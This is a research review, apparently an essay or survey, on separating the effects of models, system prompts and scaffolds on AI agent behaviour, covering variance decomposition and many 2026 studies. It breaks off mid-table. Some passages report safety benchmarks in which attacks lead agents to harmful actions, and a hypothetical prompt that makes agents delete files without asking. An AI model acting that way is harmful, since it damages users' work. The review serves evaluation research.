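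The post used extracted prompts and acknowledges that an extracted prompt represents one session. In its collection, Claude Code's prompt was less than half as long as Codex's, whereas Mason found Claude Code's to be much longer. Mason included tool definitions, which may explain much of the discrepancy, but the two studies clearly used different text as "Claude Code's prompt."

The post describes the change in detail only for Opus 4.5. This is evidence that a prompt can change how Claude works, but it does not show how much of the difference between Claude Code and Codex comes from their prompts. Determining that would require knowing how GPT works with each prompt in the same scaffold.

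### Larger swaps

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) moved system prompts between models without editing them. For each source model, it used an automatic search to find ten prompts that made the model's creative answers more varied, then tested transferred prompts on 95 new requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, transferred prompts produced 84–112% of the gains in diversity and novelty that each model got from its own prompts. On the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, prompts from Llama and Mistral produced only 64–67% of the gain in diversity.

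These percentages compare improvements over a baseline, so 100% means that another model's prompt worked as well as the model's own. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) likewise found that prompts optimised on Qwen3-8B still helped other models in most tests. However, such searches select prompts for their results, and a prompt that improves several models' scores may change their behaviour in different ways.

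Most of the larger experiments on agents swap whole scaffolds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with one tool. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, switching scaffolds changed the pass/fail result on a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same configuration also changed the result on 13%, while switching models changed it on 26%.

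Some pairings showed much larger effects, in opposite directions. On those 45 tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On a larger set of easier tasks, it trailed both other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. That deficit probably came from OpenCode's code rather than its prompt. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed.

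Pass rates can also stay similar when a model's behavior changes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared models in their developers' scaffolds with the same models in a common scaffold, Inspect. On one part of the test, GLM's overall failure rate barely changed when it was moved from its developer's scaffold, ZCode, to Inspect, but failures from acting too early fell from 66% to 29% and failures to act rose from 1% to 37%.

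Safety tests have produced mixed results on how much the scaffold matters. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that changing the scaffold could raise a model's *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that lead the agent to do something harmful, more than fourfold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot scaffold, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. *ActBench* (2026) found that changing the model mattered more than changing the scaffold. But its scaffold comparison used only one model, which had an attack success rate of at least 73.7% in every scaffold. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that harm was common among weaker models regardless of the scaffold, while stronger models' safety depended more on it. *ActBench* may therefore have found a smaller scaffold effect partly because it tested a vulnerable model.

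An agent can have a lower rate of harm because it acts less, not because it is more careful. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex rarely made either harmful or harmless changes to files when it ran in the Codex scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate rose from 20.5% in the benchmark's own scaffold to 24.4% in Claude Code, but its rate of harmless changes also rose, from 65.0% to 70.9%, so it may have become more active rather than less cautious. Experimenters should measure legitimate actions alongside harmful ones. They should also repeat any scaffold swap with only the prompt changed before attributing the difference to the prompt.

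### Why each cell needs its own history

If an experimenter saves money by recording an agent's first steps once and continuing from that point with different prompts, the recorded history can affect the later steps more than the new prompt does.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund for 15 steps, with maximising profit as the goal in their system prompt. The team then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, kept the history and ran ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt it, although Sonnet with extended reasoning usually did.

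If this were a prompt swap, the experimenter would conclude that the prompt had a large effect on GPT and almost none on Qwen. But Qwen might have followed the emissions goal if it had started with an empty history. The difference would reflect how strongly each model continues an established pattern rather than how it responds to the prompt.

A history can also transfer one model's habits to another. Choi and colleagues tested this with sequences of related tasks, such as buying six compatible products on a shared budget. One model completed the early tasks, then another took over in the same scaffold with the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions.

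With its own history, Qwen3.5-27B used an average of 8.2 words per product search, and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B used 3.8. Given the smaller model's history, the larger one used about 4.5, a normalised shift of 0.85. Given the larger model's history, the smaller one used about 7.9, a shift of 0.94. Other habits, such as mentioning the budget or checking work, shifted in similar ways. The larger model also completed fewer tasks, and this pattern persisted in runs where both histories contained the same successes and failures.

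Replacing the inherited record with a summary generally reduced the transfer. For words per search, the shifts fell to 0.46 for the larger model and −0.17 for the smaller one. However, the summaries also had effects of their own. In a web research task, the models normally made 4.3 and 3.0 searches per session, but about 9.6 and 8.4 with summaries. Choi and colleagues attribute this increase to the summarised context. The normalised shifts were −3.93 and 4.04 because both models searched more, not because one moved away from the other's habit and the other exaggerated it.

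The results come from single runs, and most of the habits were chosen because they distinguished the two Qwen models, so the typical size of the effect is uncertain. Leading closed models could not be tested as agents because their providers do not release the raw reasoning. Still, the transfer appeared in both directions and in several pairs of models.

Clearing the conversation does not remove the previous model's influence if its changes to the files remain. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 began programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 took them over. Opus solved 79.2% of these tasks when it worked alone but 69.2% when it inherited Haiku's full history. Deleting the history while keeping Haiku's edits raised the figure only to 72.4%, so the half-finished edits probably hurt Opus's performance too.

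In a prompt swap, every run should begin with an empty history, empty memory files and a fresh copy of the project, so that the model and prompt being tested generate everything that follows. Much of a prompt's effect may come through early actions. If prompt b leads model A to ask a question at the second step, the answer will influence the rest of the run. Starting from a history recorded with prompt a would exclude that influence.

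A fixed history is still useful for the narrower question of how a prompt changes the next action in an identical situation. An experimenter can use it to find the step at which two prompts begin to produce different behaviour, but should report that finding separately from the results of the swap.

### What different patterns support

The following hypothetical rates show four clear outcomes.

| Pattern | A with a | A with b | B with a | B with b | Shift for A | Shift for B |
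|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour follows the prompt | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour follows the model | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour appears only in A's native pair | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour appears in both native pairs only | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | Undefined | Undefined |

If behaviour follows the prompt, the instructions explain the difference between these two agents. Willingness to refuse can come close to following the prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave 13 models several families of system prompts, and every model refused more readily with prompts that favoured refusing than with prompts that favoured answering. The prompts had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well models distinguished requests they should refuse from the rest. Those prompts addressed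 refusal directly, whereas native prompts may not. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a large study of leaked system prompts, found that they mostly contain operational instructions rather than text about values or refusals.

When behaviour follows the model, we can safely conclude only that these two prompts do not explain the difference. For example, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) moved Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 from their native scaffolds to OpenCode and gave them 80 problems in each of two obscure programming languages. Each model solved one or two fewer problems per language than in its native scaffold, and GPT-5.4 still solved 15 more than Claude Opus 4.6 in both.

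*V³AST-Bench* seems to show the same for safety. In the Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded on 97.2% of the tests of ordinary competence, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points. However, the two models may have received different prompts, since Codex CLI can use different instructions for different models.

A behaviour that appears only in a native pair depends on the combination of model and prompt. Training can produce this dependence. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) found that training a model on web tasks made its preferences among actions specific to the scaffold it trained in. In *CoTrace* (2026), one trained model solved 24.7% of programming tasks in a third-party scaffold and 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. The model finished without submitting any code in 155 cases in the third-party scaffold and 64 in the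 other.

Before attributing such a result to training, the experimenter should rule out a missing tool, a harmful edit to the prompt or a faulty translation service, because these affect only the swapped cells. If model A still shows the behaviour with the common prompt, the behaviour does not require prompt a, and prompt b is probably suppressing it. When a behaviour is equally common in both native pairs and disappears in both swapped ones, the normalised shift is undefined because the baselines are equal, and the pattern is visible only in the rates themselves.

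The same swap can affect some behaviours more than others. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found that the mix of searching, editing and testing differed far more between scaffolds than between two trained versions of the same model. Yet Liu and Han found that a model moved to a new scaffold edited nearly the same files as before. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs of the same model in different scaffolds scored 0.79, two runs of the same configuration scored 0.80, and two different models in the same scaffold scored 0.74. The steps an agent takes may therefore depend heavily on its scaffold even when the files it changes depend mostly on its model, so each behaviour needs its own comparison.

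## Dividing the variance among model, prompt, their interaction and chance

A prompt swap compares two agents. Ten models and ten prompts yield 2,025 possible two-by-two tables, too many to interpret one by one. *Analysis of variance* summarises the whole grid of results. It measures how widely the results are spread, then divides that spread among the model, the prompt, their interaction and whatever is left over. Each factor's fraction of the spread is its *variance share*.

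### Sums of squares

The method treats each result as a sum:

result = mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + task + residual

The mean is the average over all models, prompts, tasks and runs. The model term is the difference between one model's average and that mean, and the prompt and task terms are the same difference for a prompt and a task. The model-by-prompt term is the interaction, the part of a cell's rate that remains after adding the model and prompt terms to the mean. The task term cancels when comparing cells that contain the same tasks. The residual contains chance variation between runs, plus anything the equation omits, such as a task that triggers the measured behavior in only one of the models.

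In the earlier two-by-two example, model A has rates of 40% with prompt a and 15% with prompt b, and model B has rates of 20% and 10%. The mean of the four rates is 21.25%. Model A's average is 6.25 points above the mean and model B's is 6.25 below, while prompt a's average is 8.75 points above and prompt b's is 8.75 below. If the model and prompt effects simply added, model A with prompt a would have a rate of 21.25 + 6.25 + 8.75 = 36.25%. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction term is 3.75 points. The other three cells also differ from their additive values by 3.75 points, some above and some below.

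Squaring a term and adding the squares over all four cells gives its *sum of squares*.

| Source | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 × 6.25² | 156.25 | 30% |
| Prompt | 4 × 8.75² | 306.25 | 59% |
| Interaction | 4 × 3.75² | 56.25 | 11% |
| Total | | 518.75 | 100% |

Statisticians call such a share *eta squared*:

η² = sum of squares for one factor / total sum of squares

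The parts add up exactly to the total variance when the design is balanced, with the same number of runs in every cell. Variance shares use squared effects, which exaggerates the difference between large and small ones. The prompt's effect is 1.4 times the model's in percentage points, but its share of the variance is almost twice the model's.

These shares divide the variance between cells. An analyst could instead divide the variance between individual runs, scoring each run 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. In the example, 92% of that variance lies within cells, because runs of the same configuration turn out differently. The model's share falls to 2.3%, the prompt's to 4.6% and the interaction's to 0.8%. Liu and Han cite an analysis of this kind in which the choice of agent explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes. The agent can still matter when its share is this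 small. In the example, the model's 2.3% corresponds to an average difference of 12.5 percentage points between the models.

Chance also affects the shares of variance between cells, because every measured rate contains sampling error. With 50 independent runs per cell, that error adds about 31 on average to each of the three sums of squares, which is more than half the true interaction. Even if the model and prompt did not interact, they would still appear to. Repeating the whole experiment lets the analyst measure this noise and report it separately.

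In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran every combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds three times on 107 medical tasks. They averaged the scores within each repeat and divided the variance of those averages. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeats for 18%.

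### What one extreme prompt does to the shares

Suppose the experimenter adds prompt c, which tells the agent to delete anything it does not need. Under this prompt, model A deletes files without asking in 90% of runs and model B in 85%. The rates under prompts a and b do not change.

| Prompts in the experiment | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 30.1% | 59.0% | 10.8% |
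| a, b and c | 2.3% | 96.5% | 1.2% |
| a and a light rewording of a | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Adding prompt c cuts the model's share of the variance from 30% to 2% because it makes the total variance about twelve times as large. The models still differ by 20 points with prompt a and by 5 with prompt b, and the average difference between them falls only from 12.5 points to 10.

In the last row, by contrast, the experimenter tests only prompt a and a rewording of it that gives rates of 38% and 20%, and the model's share is over 99%. Neither model changes across the three experiments. A variance share describes the prompts and models that the experimenter sampled, so "behaviour is 30% model" can't be a property of the models.

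Researchers face the same choice in real studies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with four wordings of the instructions. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings, and the terms involving prompts contributed 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off replies wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%.

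The selection of models matters just as much. On the *MedicalHarness* tasks that involve finding facts in long patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when the analysis covered all five models, but 1.45 times as much when it covered only three. Leaving out two models therefore reversed which factor mattered more.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three were close together on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model in three scaffolds, which ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks, error recovery and rollback. Calculated from their success rates, about 3% of the variance comes from the model, 88% from the scaffold and 9% from their interaction. The scaffold's share is likely to be large when the models are similar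 and the scaffolds are deliberately different. Zhang and colleagues restrict their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and do not present the size of the effect as universal.

An experimenter should therefore choose prompts that represent those being studied, such as the native prompts of several widely used coding agents. Reporting each effect in percentage points alongside its share of the variance lets readers see whether a share is small because the effect is small or because the experiment compared extremes of another factor.

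### Random effects

The calculation so far treats the models and prompts as *fixed effects*, meaning it describes only the ones in the experiment. A *random-effects model* treats them as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. These estimates are called *variance components*.

The same four rates then give different shares. With only two prompts, an interaction does not average out, so part of the difference between the models' averages may be interaction. The random-effects calculation corrects for this by subtracting the interaction's sum of squares from the model's and dividing by the number of prompts, which gives (156.25 − 56.25) / 2 = 50. The same correction for the prompt gives (306.25 − 56.25) / 2 = 125. The interaction component remains 56.25 and still includes any sampling error. The shares are now 22% model, 54% prompt and 24% interaction,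 with the interaction's share more than doubled.

Two models and two prompts are also far too few to describe a population. If effects follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from two values extends from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. With ten values, the interval extends from about half the estimate to about three times it. More runs per cell would not narrow these intervals much, because they are wide due to the small number of models and prompts.

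Treating prompts as random makes sense when they are interchangeable. Messing requires variants that differ only in wording and keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. The native prompts of Claude Code and Codex CLI are not interchangeable, because their developers wrote them for particular models and the prompts contain different instructions. Fixed effects are the right choice for a question about those two prompts.

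### The logistic form for yes-or-no outcomes

A behaviour that either occurs or does not causes a further problem, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Adding a model effect to a prompt effect can predict a rate of 105%. A *logistic model* avoids this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = mean + model + prompt + model-by-prompt + task

Here p is the probability that the behaviour occurs in one run. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Each additional unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so moving from 50% to 73% adds one unit, and so does moving from 88% to 95%.

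Changing the scale also changes the shares. On the log-odds scale, the variance in the two-by-two example is 30% model, 66% prompt and 4% interaction. When the rates are measured in percentage points, the interaction share is 11%. Much of that interaction arises because model B's rates are closer to zero and have less room to fall. An analyst who reports an interaction share should name the scale.

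### Which errors shrink with more runs

*Generalisability theory* uses variance components to plan experiments. Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the standard account in 1972 for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the examiner and the question as well as on the pupil. The researcher first states what the scores should distinguish, such as models, and which conditions would be equally acceptable, such as a range of prompts and tasks. The researcher then estimates the variance components in a first study and uses them to predict how precise other designs would be before collecting more data.

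The result depends on those choices. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), reliability belongs to the combination of the object being measured, a range of conditions and a design, not to a benchmark alone. For example, a benchmark might rank models reliably under one prompt but not across prompts in general.

Messing applies the theory to language models and counts different scaffolds as different prompt variants, since each sets its own system prompt and tools. His formula divides each source of variance by the number of times the experiment samples it. For the difference between two models that share the same prompts and tasks, it simplifies to:

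variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(model-by-prompt) / P + σ²(model-by-task) / T + σ²(residual) / (P × T × R)]

P is the number of prompts, T is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs of each task with each prompt. The σ² terms are the variance components. Effects that prompts or tasks have equally on both models cancel out. More runs reduce only the last term, more tasks reduce the second and third terms, and only more prompts reduce the first.

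Suppose a behaviour occurs in about 30% of runs, and the interaction shifts each pairing of model and prompt by a typical 4 points. That is close to the 3.5 points that Messing estimated for models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Leaving task differences aside, the formula gives these errors for the difference between two models:

| Runs for each model | Standard error from chance | Standard error from the choice of prompts | 95% margin |
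|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with one prompt | 4.6 points | 5.7 points | ±14 points |
| 20,000 with one prompt | 0.5 points | 5.7 points | ±11 points |
| 200 spread over ten prompts | 4.6 points | 1.8 points | ±10 points |
| 2,000 spread over ten prompts | 1.4 points | 1.8 points | ±5 points |

For a claim about prompts in general, 200 runs spread over ten prompts give a smaller margin of error than 20,000 runs of one prompt. If the claim is about one named prompt, the choice of prompt adds no error, and more runs of that prompt will reduce the margin.

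Ignoring the variance terms that do not shrink as a study grows makes the confidence intervals of large studies too narrow. Messing showed this by having models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed the interval around the result from that judge and prompt, which differed from the average.

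Messing also reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench by 17 models in six scaffolds. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. After Messing added the uncertainty from tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Agreement between repeated runs can overstate how reliable a grade is. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three models grading 120 pieces of writing using four versions of the same instructions. Repeated grades from the same model and wording had a reliability of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Once Kishore counted the choice of model and wording as sources of error, the reliability of a single grade fell to 0.74. Repeating the same model and wording five times raised it only to 0.78, while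 using four grades, from two models given two wordings each, raised it to 0.88.

### Dividing the success of coding agents

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the effects of models and scaffolds. It analyses 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, each covering all 500 programming tasks, that developers submitted to public leaderboards between October 2023 and September 2026. Bulut used a logistic random-effects model with terms for the model, the scaffold, the specific model-scaffold pair and the difficulty of each task. After allowing for task difficulty, he divided the variance in ability, measured in log-odds, among the model, the scaffold and the pair.

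| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed subset of 35 runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, crossed subset of 98 runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy because the data are mostly *uncrossed*. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If model A ran only in scaffold a, with 40% success, and model B ran only in scaffold b, with 10%, the 30-point gap could come from the models, the scaffolds, or any mix of the two. All of these explanations would fit the data equally well. A random-effects program still produces an estimate, but the split depends largely on its assumptions about how models and scaffolds vary.

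Data are *crossed* when the same model runs in several scaffolds and the same scaffold runs several models. To find the crossed part of the leaderboard, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold had only one model. This left ten models and ten scaffolds. The scaffold's share of the variance dropped from 38% to 14%, but the subset is so small that the intervals are wide: 54–93% for the model, 2–39% for the scaffold and 2–14% for the model–scaffold pair.

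Terminal-Bench gives better evidence. More than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds, and most runs attempted each task five times. Terminal-Bench also tested many models in a single reference scaffold. The intervals for all runs are 82–93% for the model, 4–14% for the scaffold and 2–6% for the pair. When Bulut estimated each model's effect without any runs from the reference scaffold, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' abilities in that scaffold.

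The model's share is much larger here than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, partly because the leaderboards span years of progress. The SWE-bench runs solve anywhere from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks. Including old, weak models raises the model's share, just as including prompt c raised the prompt's share. A customer choosing among three leading models from the same month is comparing a much narrower range, so the scaffold may matter more to that customer than Bulut's shares suggest.

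### Whether model and scaffold effects simply add up

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, had earlier concluded that the effects of model and scaffold add together. Their statistical model gives each language model one ability score and each scaffold another, adds the two and subtracts the difficulty of the task to get the log-odds of success. It has no interaction term, yet it predicted the results of unseen combinations almost as well as a version fitted to all the results. Ge and colleagues also tried a simple kind of interaction, in which each language model has its own sensitivity to scaffolds, but it did not noticeably improve the predictions.

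This is weaker evidence against interaction than it seems. The test measured how well the statistical model ranked successes above failures, and Bulut found that most of the accuracy of such rankings comes from estimating which tasks are hard. In addition, 46 of the 72 scaffolds in one of Ge and colleagues' analyses appeared only once, and the ability score of such a scaffold can absorb any interaction with the AI model it ran. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may fail as developers increasingly train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

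*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It tests for interactions in sets of two models and two scaffolds where all four combinations had run on SWE-bench Verified. Six of the nine tests showed a significant interaction after correction for multiple testing. EPAM's agent beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. Some comparisons reversed. EPAM's agent did better than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o, an interaction of about 15 percentage points.

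Liu and colleagues also report that a purely additive model explained 98.9% of the variance in a connected set of 20 cells. This supports Ge and colleagues less strongly than it appears to, because the model has 16 adjustable numbers to describe ten scaffolds and seven models. With that many, it would explain about 79% of the variance in 20 cells of pure noise.

Their interaction tests account for the choice of tasks but not for differences between runs, and most combinations had only one submission. Three submissions with the same scaffold and model names solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. A new scaffold version between submissions could therefore produce a difference as large as the interactions they found.

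Bulut tested additivity by fitting his model with and without the pair term. In the crossed subset of SWE-bench, removing the term worsened the fit by 184.9, where about 3.8 is enough for significance at the 5% level. The result for Terminal-Bench was similar, so strict additivity is wrong for these data. But the pair term also absorbs unlabelled differences in scaffold version, prompt and number of attempts, as well as differences between runs, so the test does not show that the departure from additivity is all interaction.

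The pairing of model and scaffold can matter in practice even when it explains a small share of the variance. In the crossed SWE-bench subset, the pair effect has a standard deviation of about 0.56 log-odds. A pairing one standard deviation better than its model and scaffold would separately predict raises the chance of solving a task from 50% to 64%. A model one standard deviation above average raises it from 50% to 91%, so the model explains much more of the variance. Adding the separate model and scaffold effects gives useful forecasts, as Ge and colleagues argue, but it can lead to choosing the wrong scaffold for a particular model, as Liu and colleagues argue.

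All of these studies compare whole scaffolds, so the scaffold's 5–14% share of the variance is neither an estimate nor an upper limit for the effect of the system prompt. They also measure task success, and the variance in conduct may divide very differently. Researchers have also calculated variance shares for political answers, preferences and creative work, and those shares depend just as much on the prompts and models in each sample.

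### Signs of an unreliable decomposition

Readers can check a published set of shares for five problems.

- **Uncrossed data.** The paper should report how many models ran with more than one prompt and how many prompts ran with more than one model. If most appear only once, the split between model and prompt rests mainly on the statistical assumptions.

- **No interaction term.** The analysis then has to put the interaction somewhere else. When Bulut removed the pair term from the crossed SWE-bench subset, the scaffold's share rose from 14% to 19%.

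- **One run per cell.** Without repeats, interaction and chance are indistinguishable. Liu and Han note that earlier comparisons of scaffolds ran each combination only once or twice. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, attributes 52.3% of its variance to tasks and 15.9% to configurations, and leaves 31.8% as a mixture of interaction and residual. The paper takes the size of this remainder as a sign that agents specialise in different tasks, but some of it may be noise.

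- **Rates near 0% or 100%.** Such rates can hide large differences between models, and chance can dominate what little variation remains. On the *MedicalHarness* workflow tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeats accounted for 40% of the variance and the model for 36%. At the other end of the scale, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that configurations with higher scores varied less from run to run, so a single noise estimate for all cells would be too high for some and too low for others.

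- **Shares without intervals.** In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Eta squared also tends to be too high in small grids, so Zhang and colleagues recommend accompanying it with a corrected measure or an interval from resampling. They also advise counting how often the ranking of two models reverses between scaffolds, because an interaction can be large without changing any ranking.

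## How strongly published studies find behaviour depends on prompts

Published estimates of the prompt's share of the variance in behaviour run from under 4% to over 90%. Much of the disagreement comes from how different the tested prompts are. Researchers change prompts in three main ways:

- *Rewording* keeps the instruction and changes its phrasing, spelling or layout.
- *Different policies* tell the model to handle the same job in different ways, such as "reply briefly" and "reply in full".
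- *Opposed personas* tell the model to adopt the views of characters who disagree, such as a revolutionary socialist and a hardline free-marketeer.

### Policies for agents on a forum

*Toward Agentic Governance* examines how models respond when someone challenges a forum post. It uses about 71,000 post-and-challenge pairs from Reddit and Moltbook, another public discussion site. The model plays a forum user and either replies or declines to reply. The researchers varied the model snapshot, the provider, the access route (a command-line agent or a bare API) and the policy in the prompt.

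To vary the policy, they gave otherwise identical prompts five different endings. One contained no policy and only asked how the author of the post would respond. A conditional policy told the model to answer substantive challenges but let it decline any that were off-topic or in bad faith. The other three told it always to decline, always to reply with a brief acknowledgement, or always to answer in full. These are the shares of challenges that each model declined:

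| Model | No policy | Conditional policy | Always decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 51.5% | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, in Codex | 12.3% | 40.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 31.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |

No model declined under the two policies that required a reply. Direct orders therefore almost eliminated the differences between models, although Claude and Llama still answered about 6% of the challenges they should have declined. Llama's true figure is probably lower, because the automatic scoring missed some of its refusals. The researchers read ten of the replies Llama had apparently written against orders and found that five were refusals with an explanation.

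The conditional policy's effects varied much more between models. It raised the rate by 40 percentage points in gpt-oss-20B, by 15 in Claude and not at all in Llama. The researchers had fitted its wording to data from Claude, which may partly explain why it had no effect on Llama.

Dividing the variance in these rates shows how much depends on the choice of policies.

| Policies included | Policy | Model | Interaction |
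|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 90.3% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| No policy and conditional policy only | 25.0% | 65.5% | 9.4% |

Both rows use the same six models and the same task. With all five policies, the prompt seems to matter about 28 times as much as the model, but without the three absolute orders, the model matters more than twice as much as the prompt. A few extreme instructions account for most of the total, as in the earlier example of a prompt that told agents to delete freely.

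The study's evidence about agents is also narrower than its title suggests. Each policy was one to three sentences long and came after the post and the challenge, so it resembled a line in a user's request more than a product's system prompt. The study measured a single written reply rather than a series of actions. "Declining" meant staying silent in an argument, which is different from refusing a dangerous request.

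Changing the context can affect behaviour as much as a policy does. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the name of the forum, keeping the post and the challenge the same. Claude's rate of declining ranged from 42.7% for one Moltbook community to 97.7% for a Reddit one. The prompt asked how a typical member of that forum would respond, so part of this range reflects what the model has learned about different communities.

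### Conflicting explanations for a 25-point gap

The 25-point gap mentioned earlier between Claude Code's rates under its default model name (32%) and with Claude Opus 4.7 specified (7%) comes from a Reddit forum about building computers. The study's introduction attributes the gap to an unannounced change of model version, while the results section attributes most of it to the scaffold and the system prompt. The study's table does not support the results section's explanation.

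| Configuration | Declined | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, called directly | 8% | ±4 points |
| Opus 4.7, in Claude Code | 7% | ±1.5 points |
| Opus 4.6, in Claude Code | 32% | ±15 points |

Moving Opus 4.7 into Claude Code, with its default system prompt and tools, made no measurable difference. A 25-point gap appeared only between two models in the same scaffold. Yet according to an appendix, the model version accounts for only 2.5 of those points, the scaffold without its system prompt for 12.5, and the system prompt for 10.

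These figures could be consistent if Claude Code affects the two models differently. If it makes Opus 4.6 decline more often but doesn't affect Opus 4.7, the share of the gap attributed to the model depends on whether the model or the scaffold is changed first. Testing this would require the rate at which Opus 4.6 declines when called directly, which the table omits.

The sample is too small to settle the matter anyway. The 32% comes from 40 challenges, and the cells behind the appendix's breakdown are about the same size. The margins of error are roughly 15 points, so the components of 10 and 12.5 points could easily be zero. On two Moltbook communities, there was almost no gap between the versions.

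Another experiment in the study gives better evidence that Claude Code affects Opus 4.7. When the prompt included the text of the challenge, the model declined 51.3% of the time in Claude Code and 40.5% when called directly. When the prompt mentioned only that someone had replied, the rates were 20.0% and 35.4%. Claude Code raised the rate by 11 points in the first situation and lowered it by 15 in the second. The averages across both situations are 36% and 38%, so comparing only those would have missed the effect. Claude Code's tools and message format may have contributed along with its system prompt.

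### Opposed political personas

Most of the larger studies measure answers to questions rather than agents' actions. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 12 political personas as system prompts and with a baseline prompt that had no persona. The personas ranged from moderate to extreme, and each was described in 70 to 250 words addressed to "you". Every model took a 70-question political test ten times under each of the 13 conditions, choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for each question, which produced 63,700 answers in total.

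| Scale | Persona | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (left to market) | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Society (progress to tradition) | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The shifts came from the personas' content rather than their length. In a check on DeepSeek's model, a neutral 228-word persona moved its position by 3.9 points on scales from 0 to 100, while the extreme political personas moved it by an average of 37.8. The test format may have exaggerated the effect, because models had to choose a label and could not give a qualified answer.

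Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' large share is "partly by construction", since they wrote the personas to cover the political range. But they argue that the model's small share is a real finding. They reason that a model with rigid guardrails would have held the same position across personas, which would have given the model a substantial share.

A small example shows why this argument fails. Suppose a score of 100 is fully left-wing, and model B ignores its persona entirely.

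| | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
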